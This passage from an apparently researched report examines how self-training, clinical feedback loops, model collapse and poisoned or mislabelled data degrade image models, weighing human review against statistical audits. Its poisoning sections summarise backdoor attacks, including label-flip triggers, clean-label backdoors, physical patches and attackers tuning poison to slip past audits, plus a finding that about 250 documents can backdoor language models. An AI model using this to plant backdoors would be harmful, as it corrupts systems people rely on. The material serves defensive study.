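Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a model on 500 human-labelled images and used its predictions as labels for the other images, updating those labels after each pass through the data. The model misclassified 52.4% of the validation images, and its confidence in its wrong predictions rose during training. A model trained on the 500 human labels alone had an error rate of 43.6%, so adding the unlabelled images may have increased the error rate.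 The comparison is rough, because the second model had extra safeguards against overfitting and a different test set.

Two changes to the training procedure helped. One was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and so discourages extreme confidence. The other was to put at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch of 100, where there would otherwise have been about one.

| Training procedure | Error with 500 human labels | Error with 4,000 human labels |
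|---|---|---|
| Basic self-training | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human-labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The guaranteed minimum of labelled examples per batch required no new labels, because the model trained on the same 500 more often. But with 64 per batch, the error rose again to 19.4%. Having 4,000 human labels prevented most of the damage even without the changes. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also found that confirmation bias is worse when labels are scarce, and that mistakes early in training matter most.

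These results may not carry over to rare diseases. Arazo and colleagues studied only equally common classes, and their method penalises a model for favouring some classes over others. In a yes-or-no task, the same penalty would push the hospital group's model towards flagging half of all patients. Developers could set the target rate to 2%, but they would need fresh human labels to know when the true rate had changed. Medical imaging researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *DualFete* (2025), on outlining structures in medical scans, describes models that become overconfident in their mistakes, which are then hard to correct.

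### When the mistake passes through a doctor

In a feedback loop, a model's mistakes return to its training data as what appear to be human labels. Suppose radiologists confirm all 1,600 of the model's correct alarms and also accept one in ten of its false ones. Software that extracts labels from their reports would collect 2,090 positive labels, of which 490 (23%) would be wrong, each from a report with a radiologist's name on it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to reduce such loops in systems that keep learning.

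The main experiments are simulations on intensive-care records, not images. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues used 31,269 records to train models that predict death. If doctors believe a wrong prediction of death, they may switch a patient from treatment to palliative care. The patient then dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. In the simulation, doctors always believed the model, and every wrong prediction of death became a recorded death.

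The model at first wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, and that share kept rising over 50 updates. It rose because the team reset the threshold after every update using data that included the false deaths. The ranking of patients hardly changed, so the AUROC stayed flat, and a release check based on it would have passed every version.

Adam and colleagues also compared updated models with a fixed model trained on the earliest records. The updated models did clearly better without the feedback loop but worse with it. This result supports having people approve each update before it is used, but it is a worst case, and the false-alarm rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. Keeping the original training data also slowed the damage, whereas learning only from the newest records made it worse.

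Filtering by confidence did not help much. Discarding the flagged patients the model was least confident about worked worse than discarding positive cases at random. Discarding every new patient the model had flagged worked best. For the hospital group, that would remove 80% of the new cases of collapsed lung, including most of the obvious ones.

In a later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues tested software that searches for wrong labels. It was worse at finding the model's mistakes than randomly scattered ones, and on one of two datasets it found the model's mistakes no better than chance. Correcting a random half of the mistakes preserved performance better than using a stricter threshold that initially halved their number. This is some of the best evidence that human correction adds something a threshold cannot.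 The largest networks also deteriorated fastest when false alarms were common, though standard methods of limiting overfitting helped considerably. This is a concern for vision because image models are usually large.

### When a correct warning spoils the label

A model can also corrupt its future training data when its predictions are accurate and people act on them. If it correctly predicts that a patient is likely to die without treatment and doctors then save the patient, the record links dangerous symptoms to survival. A model retrained on such records underestimates how dangerous those symptoms are.

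*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) used data from 130,000 patients to simulate retraining a model after its warnings had prevented some deaths. When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. The simulation also assumed that a few patients died of neglect after the model had cleared them, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole drop.

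Evidence from a Toronto hospital suggests a smaller effect. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, a system that warns when patients are deteriorating. They then simulated retraining with values based on what doctors had done. Each retraining lowered the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Their estimate is probably the better guide to the effect's size because it starts from observed behaviour, though it covers only one system.

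The X-ray model is less exposed to this risk, because successful treatment doesn't change what an earlier image showed, unless developers take labels from later tests. A CT scan can normally reveal a collapse that the X-ray model missed. But if a doctor has inserted a drain before the scan, the lung may have expanded again, and developers would wrongly label the X-ray as normal. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that interventions can also bias the evaluation of a model.

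Independent outcomes are still the best way to break a feedback loop, provided that developers record any treatment given before the outcome. In cancer screening, a biopsy provides a label based on tissue instead of the image. But doctors mostly biopsy patients whose images look suspicious, so a cancer that both the model and the radiologist missed may stay labelled "healthy" until symptoms appear. Developers therefore also need follow-up data on patients whom nobody flagged.

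### How rare cases disappear

Model collapse mainly concerns generative models, which create images or text. It matters for vision because developers may add generated images of rare cases to their training data. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the 2024 work of Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained on earlier models' output first lose rare events and later produce only a narrow range of results.

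Sampling alone can cause the early loss of rare cases. Suppose one kind of collapsed lung appears in one of every 10,000 images, and each new model trains on 5,000 images generated by the previous one. The chance that none of the 5,000 shows it is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. A model trained without any examples of the condition is unlikely to generate it, so later models have little chance of recovering it. Pseudo-labelling real X-rays is safer in this respect, because the rare image is still in the archive and somebody can correct its label.

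*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studied medical models trained on unverified AI-generated records. Findings such as collapsed lungs disappeared from the generated material. The rate of false reassurance, in which a model issues a reassuring report despite a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40%. In a blind assessment, physicians judged the documentation clinically useless after two generations.

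Whether this happens elsewhere depends largely on whether developers keep their real data or replace it. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* cites experiments by Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in which replacing real data with generated data reliably caused collapse, while adding generated data to the real data could keep performance stable. It recommends capping the share of generated data and keeping a set of real examples that developers never use for training, much like a trusted set.

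*Context Collapse* cites a more pessimistic theoretical result, that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The two findings are compatible, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. Part of the dispute is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data, so a collapsed model may still be useful.

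### Adapting for too long

Test-time adaptation can fail faster because the model learns from its own answers on every batch. Over a long stream of images, it may eventually assign nearly all of them to a few classes. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested this in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, using ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, such as blur, that gradually changed from one kind to another. They used ETA, a method that, like TENT, makes a model's answers more confident. The table shows the share of images the model classified correctly.

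| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| Adaptation without resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| Full reset at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| Reset when answers become too concentrated | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

Resets help, and they need no human labels while the model is running. Restoring the original model at fixed intervals erases accumulated mistakes, but also anything useful the model has learned. Lim and colleagues instead monitored how concentrated the model's answers were in each batch. When concentration rose above its running average, software reset part of the model, starting with the layers nearest the output.

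This alarm would probably work less well for collapsed lungs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a model that gives every image the same answer stands out. The hospital group's model should call about 98% of X-rays normal, so a model that had failed completely and called them all normal would look almost the same. Resets also can't make a model suitable for images it could never classify correctly. The study's best accuracy on the hard stream was only 28.1%, achieved by combining these resets with ROID on a different type of network from the one in the table. A safety-critical system should stop and alert someone long before its accuracy falls that low.

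### How many human labels are enough

There is no general minimum, because the number depends on how rare the condition is and which images people check. In the X-ray example, radiologists could remove the 4,900 false alarms by checking all 6,500 positive labels, which make up 6.5% of the pool. The missed cases are much harder to find, because only about one in 234 of the "normal" labels is wrong.

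A random check of 5,000 "normal" labels would find about 21 missed collapses and leave the rest in the training data. It would be useful mainly as a warning, because it would find about 43 if the model's sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 60%. The two checks together would take 11,500 readings, or 11.5% of the pool. They would still not reliably detect a smaller decline, since a fall to 75% would raise the expected number of misses only from 21 to 27, which could easily be chance.

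*How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) proposes active learning as a remedy, in which software chooses the images that people label. If the software chooses images that the model is unsure about, it will miss the model's confident mistakes, so people should also label a random sample.

*CogCBR* offers a little evidence that partial checking can be enough. It simulated a system that screens for neurodegenerative disease using walking sensors, and varied the share of cases with clinical confirmation from 30% to 100%. Adding only cases with verified labels beat self-training at every level, and raised the AUROC from 0.75 without updates to between 0.80 and 0.84. However, the system used fewer than 100 cases and no images, and even 30% confirmation is far more than the hospital group could manage.

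A better experiment would start with a large X-ray archive that already has reliable labels, confirmed by CT where possible. Researchers would hide the labels, run 12 quarterly updates and reveal a different share of the labels in each version, from none to 20%. They would compare random checks, checks of positive labels and a mixture, both with and without a return to the original model before each update. The amount of checking needed for that archive would be the smallest share that kept sensitivity within, say, five percentage points of its starting value through all 12 updates, without more false alarms. To detect a fall of that size reliably, researchers might need up to 1,100 cases of collapsed lung in the test set, or about 55,000 X-rays if they did not select for the condition. They should also report results separately for patients without drains, because an average could hide a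 decline in that group.

An archive cannot show how radiologists react to a model's suggestions, and neither can a silent trial, because radiologists never see the suggestions. Adam and colleagues suggested in 2022 that hospitals record a clinician's opinion before and immediately after showing the prediction, for a random sample of patients. If the hospital group did this with a few hundred X-rays each quarter, it could measure how often the model changes a radiologist's opinion and exclude the doubtful labels from the next update.

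## Can reviewers and statistical audits find manipulated training data?

A model's ordinary mistakes are usually spread through the data, so reviewers will find some of them with a modest check. An attacker may alter only a few hundred images and can choose changes that are hard to see. To catch the attack, reviewers have to come across a poisoned image and recognise it.

### How many images reviewers would have to check

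If a share p of the images is poisoned, the chance that n random checks include at least one poisoned image is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* gives an example of 250 poisoned images among a million, or one in 4,000. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 1,000 images has about a 22% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to check about 12,000 images, which would take 200 hours at a minute per image.

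Reviewers need fewer checks if they know which source to suspect. In one version of the example, 50 institutions contribute 20,000 images each and all the poison comes from one of them. About 1.2% of that institution's images are poisoned, so checking 240 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. But reviewers who have no reason to suspect a particular institution would have to check 240 images from each of the 50, which is again 12,000 checks. Records of where images came from therefore save work only when something else, such as a new contractor, gives reviewers a reason to suspect a particular source.

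The hospital group's pool is smaller, so if 250 of its X-rays were poisoned, about a dozen of them would be among the 5,000 that its radiologists label. The radiologists would then have to recognise them as poisoned.

### Whether people recognise a poisoned image

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professional labellers from three companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different published attack for each. For each set, three labellers looked at every image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

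The labellers caught about 92% of the poisoned images when the attack had changed only the labels, and about 89% when it had changed both the image and the label. When it had changed only the image, they caught less than 14%. Flagging one image in ten at random would have caught 10%. The labellers also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

If radiologists did equally well against an attack that changed only the images, they would recognise one or two of the dozen poisoned X-rays and wrongly flag about 450 clean ones. In the million-image example, reviewers would have to check about 86,000 images, instead of 12,000, for a 95% chance of recognising a poisoned one. Radiologists might do better, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and X-rays are large images that they know well. Zeng and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 and call for research on higher resolutions.

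Telling people what to look for may not help much. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 participants learned what triggers typically look like and then saw groups of five images, each with one poisoned image. They picked out the poisoned image no more often than by guessing. The images came from three collections, including one of cars, so the difficulty extends beyond CIFAR-10.

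Attackers turned to such subtle changes partly because human review worked. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that inspecting about 300 images from an earlier kind of attack revealed about 20 poisoned ones, which stood out because their labels were wrong. The paper therefore introduces an attack that keeps every label correct. Such attacks typically need more poisoned images, according to NIST, so reviewing labels still makes an attacker's task harder.

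### Does the number or the share of poisoned images matter?

The value of random review also depends on whether attackers need more poisoned images for a larger dataset. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues that they don't, and that a few hundred are enough whether the dataset contains 10,000 images or a million. If so, a larger dataset offers no protection and makes the poisoned images harder to find. The table shows how many images reviewers would need to sample at random for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

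| Size of dataset | If the attacker needs 250 images | If the attacker needs 1% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 120 | About 300 |
| 100,000 | About 1,200 | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | About 12,000 | About 300 |

The best-known evidence that a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough, whatever their share of the training data, concerns language models. A 2025 experiment found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The health care review attributes this to repetition, since training uses each poisoned example several times. But training uses each clean example just as often, so repetition alone doesn't explain why the poisoned share of the data would not matter.

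A better reason is that a trigger appears only in poisoned images, so adding clean images doesn't contradict what the model learns about the trigger. This makes it plausible that a fixed number of poisoned images is enough for an image backdoor, however large the dataset. It is less plausible for an attack on one chosen X-ray, because a larger dataset would contain more correctly labelled X-rays that resemble the target.

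In experiments on images, the number of poisoned images needed varies widely. Zeng and colleagues cite a backdoor that needed 0.05% of a standard collection, or about 50 images. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on models that find military vehicles that needed far more. The whole dataset had 1,456 images, so poisoning 30% of the training set meant altering at most 437. That is within the range the health care review considers sufficient, but the attack succeeded on only 17–39% of images with the trigger. The number needed depends on the attack and the task, so 250 is an illustration and not a safety limit. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the number of clean ones.

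### Checking labels against similar images

Software can examine every image. A label audit uses statistics to search a dataset for labels that do not fit their images. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested several audits against FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. Anyone who controls the model that produces pseudo-labels could carry out such an attack.

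In the main example, the attacker changed 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, or 3%. The trigger was a faint wave pattern that appeared in none of the training images. The attacker chose the false labels so that training on them would have much the same effect as training on images with the trigger. The trained model classified 99.7% of truck pictures with the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

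Anyone can tell a truck from a deer, so a reviewer could recognise a wrong label, and a random sample of about 100 images would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But a few wrong labels would look like ordinary mistakes. Stopping the attack would also require finding most of the 1,500 wrong labels, and people would have to check nearly the whole dataset to do that.

The simplest audit Dey and Islam used is a neighbour test. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar images tend to have similar features. For each image, the test finds the 20 others with the most similar features and calculates the share whose label is different:

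d(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ 1[yⱼ ≠ yᵢ]

Here k is 20 and yᵢ is the label of image i. The sum counts the neighbours j of image i whose labels differ from yᵢ. If an image is labelled "cat" but 18 of the 20 images most similar to it are labelled "dog", it scores 0.9 and its label is suspect.

They also ran this test on a second attack, which mostly relabelled dogs as cats, using features from different networks. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one.

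| Source of the features | AUROC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| The model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| A model of the same design as the poisoned one, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The test did little better than chance on the poisoned model's features because that model had learned to fit the wrong labels. Training had moved the features of the mislabelled dogs close to those of the cats, so their nearest neighbours were cats and their labels looked right. The last row shows that the network's design was not the problem, but the method in that row is not a usable defence, since a developer who had correct labels would not need an audit.

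### What the audit deleted and what survived

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspect images and retrained the model to see whether it was safer. Their most effective audit compared each image with the average features of every class instead of with its neighbours. They also tested SPECTRE, a published defence that uses the poisoned model's own features to look for unusual images.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
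|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages on DINOv2 features | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages on DINOv2 features | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Only 1,500 labels were wrong, so SPECTRE deleted at least 8,500 clean images in each case. The class-average audit deleted at least 1,481 clean images in the truck attack and 1,228 in the dog attack. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of each class, so it could lose these without much harm. But the hospital group has only about 150 labelled X-rays of collapsed lungs, and an audit would probably delete the unusual ones first.

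Some of the surviving 24.3% is ordinary confusion, because a model trained on correct labels makes the same mistake 6.1% of the time. The rest survived because dogs and cats look alike. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted the dog pictures that could be labelled "cat" without the neighbour test flagging them. They found 265, but no truck pictures that could be labelled "deer". About a quarter of the attack also survived on two other pairs of classes with counts above zero. Faint collapsed lungs look much like healthy ones, so the hospital group should expect results closer to those for dogs and cats.

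### Why good detection can leave an unsafe model

A higher detection score did not always mean a safer model. Confident Learning, a standard method of finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959 on the dog attack, slightly above the class-average audit's 0.951. When both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% of the time after the class-average audit.

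The AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 images, but developers delete only the few thousand at the top. If one audit puts most of the wrong labels in the first 2,000 places and another puts them between places 3,000 and 6,000, both get a high AUROC because both rank them above nearly all the correct labels. But developers who delete the first 2,728 images in the second ranking leave most of the wrong labels in the training data.

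Attackers can also adapt to the audit. Dey and Islam gave a simulated attacker the audit's scoring program so it could choose wrong labels with low scores. The class-average audit then found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5% of the same labels. In a related test, one audit found 45% of the wrong labels and another found 28%, but the attack's success rates on the retrained models differed by only about two percentage points, which could be chance.

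However, hiding from the audit weakened the attack. In the related test, attacks succeeded 14–24% of the time after cleaning, compared with 94.7% for an attacker who didn't have to hide. Cleaning accounted for only four or five percentage points of that difference, so most of the protection came from restricting which labels the attacker could change. A more capable attacker might do better, because the simulated one did not redesign the whole attack around the audit.

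All these experiments used CIFAR-10, which contains the kind of everyday objects that DINOv2 already distinguishes well. Dey and Islam warn that DINOv2's features may not group medical scans usefully. If an attacker has altered only the images, this kind of audit has no wrong labels to find.

### Cleaning from a few verified examples

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) designed a method for detecting attacks that keep the labels correct. It compares every training image with a small set of images that an expert has already judged to be clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the set contains 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

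The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is a weighted average of the expert's judgements:

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here gⱼ is 1 if the expert judged image j poisoned and 0 if clean, and the weight wᵢⱼ increases with the similarity between images i and j. SAGE removes image i if the result is at least 0.5. With 20 clean examples and two poisoned ones, the result reaches 0.5 only if the poisoned examples have, on average, at least ten times the weight of the clean ones. The poison did not affect the network that measures similarity, because that network was trained on a separate image collection.

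Han and colleagues tested three attacks, running 20 trials per setting. Each attack used 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen image. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total, so about a third to a half of the removed images were clean. It reduced the attacks' success rate from 15–100% of trials to at most 5%. EPIC, an earlier defence, gave similar protection against one of these attacks but removed about 20,000 images.

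SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from about 90–94% to 13–46%, and a backdoor that still works nearly half the time is a serious fault in a safety-critical system.

In one setting of the same experiments, a version of the neighbour test found only 176 of the 500 poisoned images, but removing them cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. Confident Learning, by contrast, had left a working backdoor despite its high AUROC. Developers therefore need to test the retrained model as well as count the poisoned images an audit finds.

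The main practical difficulty is that someone has to find two poisoned images before SAGE can search for the rest. The researchers already knew which images were poisoned because they had planted them. In the million-image example, an expert who never missed a poisoned image would have to examine 8,000 images on average to find two. Investigators might find two sooner after an incident.

Mistakes in a verified set can also make a defence fail. Zeng and colleagues tested a poison detector that learns from 100 supposedly clean images. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.1% when one was poisoned. If the hospital group picked 100 images at random from a pool with 250 poisoned images in 100,000, it would have a 22% chance of including at least one poisoned image. A trusted set should therefore come from a source the attacker could not have reached.

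When no such source exists, software may be better than people at choosing the set. Zeng and colleagues' program selected entirely clean subsets under a wide range of attacks. Han and colleagues have not tested SAGE with a poisoned image among its "clean" examples, on medical images, or against an attacker who knows the method.

### Finding patches in military images

Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO developed AutoDetect to detect attacks that add a visible patch to an image. An enemy could print such a patch and attach it to a tank. AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. Because the network is trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds unusual patterns badly. The program measures the error in each small square of the image and flags the image if its largest error is much higher than the largest errors in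 a set of clean images.

On the military vehicle images, AutoDetect had an AUROC of 0.941 for patches 25 pixels wide in images 320 pixels wide. It needed only 99 clean military images to set the normal range of errors, few enough for a person to check carefully. It does not need access to the vehicle-detection model, so the poisoned labels cannot affect its results.

The method failed to detect small patches. In tests on everyday photographs with the standard settings, the AUROC fell to 0.527 for 15-pixel patches and 0.503 for 10-pixel ones, which is no better than chance. Using smaller squares raised these figures to 0.831 and 0.632, but the defender would have to guess the patch size. In Liezenga and colleagues' own tests with 30% of the training images poisoned, the most successful attack on one of the two detection models used the smallest patch and worked 39% of the time. This gives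 little support to their suggestion that small patches may matter less because they are less able to poison a model.

The attack was crude. With 20% of the images poisoned, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it succeeded up to 52% of the time, but the model became much worse on clean images, which ordinary testing would reveal. The model misclassified clean images about as often as images with the patch, so the wrong labels may have caused more of the errors than the patch did. A person looking through the data could have noticed both the wrong labels and the larger patches.

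The team added the patches digitally, so the results may differ for real patches in rain or at an angle. They also did not retrain a model on the cleaned data, so they did not test whether removing the flagged images made the model safer.

If AutoDetect wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, it would raise about 5,000 false alarms in a collection of 100,000 drone pictures. People could dismiss many of them quickly, because a patch is much easier to see than the faint changes that the labellers missed in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

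### Mathematical guarantees

New attacks may evade any detector. A certified defence instead provides a proof that an attacker who changes up to a stated number of training examples, in any way, cannot reduce a model's accuracy below a stated level.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates such limits exactly. It expresses the attacker's options, every step of training and the final test as one optimisation problem, then searches for the worst possible attack. When the search finishes, it has proved that no worse attack exists among those options.

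So far, programs can prove which attack on the training data would do the most damage only for very small models. In one test, the model had a single layer and learned from 100 artificial data points with nine numbers each. Within an hour, the program could find the worst attack and prove that it was the worst only if the attacker changed fewer than six labels. Faster methods, which estimate an upper limit on the damage, gave no useful guarantee because the lowest accuracy they could rule out was below 0%. Each proof also covers only one set of starting weights and one order of training data, so each retraining would need a new proof.

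Dividing the training data among many models and letting them vote gives another kind of guarantee. Each image goes to only one model, so one poisoned image can change at most one vote. If 70 of 100 models vote "collapsed lung" and 30 vote "normal", 19 poisoned images cannot change the result, because they could at most make the vote 51 to 49.

Protection against 250 poisoned images would take far more models. If the hospital group split 100,000 labelled X-rays among 1,000 models, at least 751 would have to agree on a result to ensure that 250 poisoned images could not change it. Each model would learn from only 100 X-rays, about three of them showing a collapsed lung, and would probably be too inaccurate to use.

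### Does independence matter more than being human?

The neighbour test's AUROC rose from 0.546 to 0.967 when the test used features from a model that had not learned from the poisoned labels. This suggests that a checker's independence from the data may matter more than whether it is a person.

In the experiment with professional labellers, people were much better than existing software at finding wrong labels. This may be partly because people judged the labels independently, whereas four of the five programs that Zeng and colleagues tested relied on a model trained on the poisoned data.

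An independent audit might delete fewer clean images than people would. People reviewing all of CIFAR-10 at the labellers' error rates would catch 92% of the wrong labels and wrongly flag about 4,400 clean images. The class-average audit could catch 90% while deleting 69 clean images in the truck attack or 2,082 in the dog attack. This comparison favours the audit because Dey and Islam used their knowledge of the poison to set the 90% cut-off. The labellers also faced different attacks.

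A checker has to be independent of the poisoned data and also able to detect the kind of change the attacker made. The professional labellers had not learned from the poisoned data, but they still missed over 86% of the changes that affected only the image.

Some methods work better with the poisoned model's features than with those of an independent model. Activation clustering looks for a separate group of images within a class, which may form only after a model has learned the trigger. On the dog attack, its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned model's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. An independent model therefore helps mainly in audits that compare an image with its label.

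A public model may also be less independent than it appears. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical attack on a supplier that provides a medical model to 50 to 200 institutions. If the hospital group used that model to audit its data, the same attacker might have tampered with both the model and the data. The review proposes comparing models from different suppliers and having people investigate unusual patterns of disagreement. Nobody has tested this proposal in clinical use, and it could create a lot of work. Expert radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases, and if the models disagreed as often, 100,000 X-rays would produce 3,000 to 5,000 disagreements.

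A fair test would give the same poisoned X-rays to radiologists, to an audit using independent features and to an audit using the poisoned model's features. Researchers would remove the same number of images in each case, retrain the model and measure how often the attack still worked. Until someone does this, the claim that independence from the poisoned model matters for X-rays is a reasonable inference from results on photographs of animals and vehicles.

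Every method also depends on something that people provide or decide.

| Method | What people supply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label audit (Dey and Islam) | A choice of independent model and a threshold for deleting images | Cannot find altered images whose labels are correct |
| SAGE (Han and colleagues) | Verified examples, including at least two poisoned images | Backdoors partly survive |
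| AutoDetect (Liezenga and colleagues) | A small set of clean images and an alarm threshold | Misses small patches |
| Exact guarantee (Sosnin and colleagues) | An estimate of how many examples an attacker could change | Works only for very small models |

People are also needed after an audit flags an image. A suspicious X-ray may be a labelling mistake, a rare case worth keeping or a sign of tampering, and its features alone may not show which. A radiologist can judge whether the image is mislabelled or rare, and an investigator can trace it to whoever supplied it. If nobody traces a poisoned image, the same source can contribute more of them to the next update.

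## How reliable are the people who label and approve?

Release checks compare a model's answers with labels that somebody has accepted as correct. If many of those labels are wrong, a good model can fail the check and a bad one can pass. Human supervision also fails if reviewers miss mistakes, take bribes or have their passwords stolen.

### Wrong labels in famous datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. A label audit flagged suspicious examples, and five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged each one they were shown. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. The rate was 0.54% for CIFAR-10, which many of the poisoning experiments used,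 and 5.8% for the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet.

The crowd workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels but agreed on a replacement for only 1,428 of them. For the rest, most workers saw both suggested objects, most saw neither, or there was no majority. Many of these "errors" therefore come from asking for one label when a photograph shows several things, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse.

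The 5.8% is a minimum, because nobody checked the images that the audit did not flag. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate of about 20%. The figures are not strictly comparable, partly because Volkov and colleagues also revised the definitions of some classes. They blame the original errors largely on minimally trained crowd workers, so ImageNet's error rate is poor evidence of how often radiologists mislabel images.

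Wrong labels are much more common among images that are difficult for models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a test of such images, about half of which come from ImageNet. Of the ImageNet images it could check against new labels, 32% had no correct label. A hospital that collects its model's apparent mistakes for retraining should check the labels first, because the model may have been right.

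Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of the models Northcutt and colleagues tested. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the labellers' systematic mistakes more than smaller ones did. If enough of a test set is mislabelled, a release check could favour the version that most closely reproduces those mistakes.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can distort a model's test results for a rare condition. Suppose the hypothetical hospital group's 1,000 test X-rays include 30 collapsed lungs, all labelled correctly, but radiologists have wrongly labelled 1% of the other 970 as collapsed. The test set then has about 40 positive labels. A perfect model would flag only the 30 real cases, so its measured sensitivity would be about 75%.

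### Missing and misplaced boxes in driving data

The most common labelling mistake in driving data is leaving out an object. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled two driving datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two collections of everyday photographs. Several people searched each image for objects, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 judged what each box contained. Relabelling raised the number of labelled objects in KITTI from 39,597 to 63,348.

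The table shows the errors in the original driving labels as a percentage of the original number of boxes. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear to at least 80% of the labellers.

| Dataset and count | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| KITTI, strict count | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
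| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, strict count | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Most of KITTI's missing objects were small, partly hidden or in areas that its makers had deliberately marked "don't care". *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) found the same pattern in a smaller check of 97 KITTI images. Its reviewers added 430 boxes to the original 566, and all but five were for cars, mostly distant, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) counted errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels equal to between 4% and 76% of the number of original labels, depending on the definition of an error.

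A single error rate for a driving dataset means little without a rule about which objects matter. A car 100 metres away is irrelevant to a parking aid but important on a motorway. If nobody draws a box around that car, ordinary training teaches the model to ignore it as background.

Using more labellers reduced errors but did not eliminate them. When experts searched a sample of the KITTI images for every visible object, they found that the original labels had missed 41.5% and the new ones 11.6%. Penquitt and colleagues also tested software that searches for label errors. It had done well on artificial errors in earlier work but did poorly on these real ones.

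### Disagreement between experts

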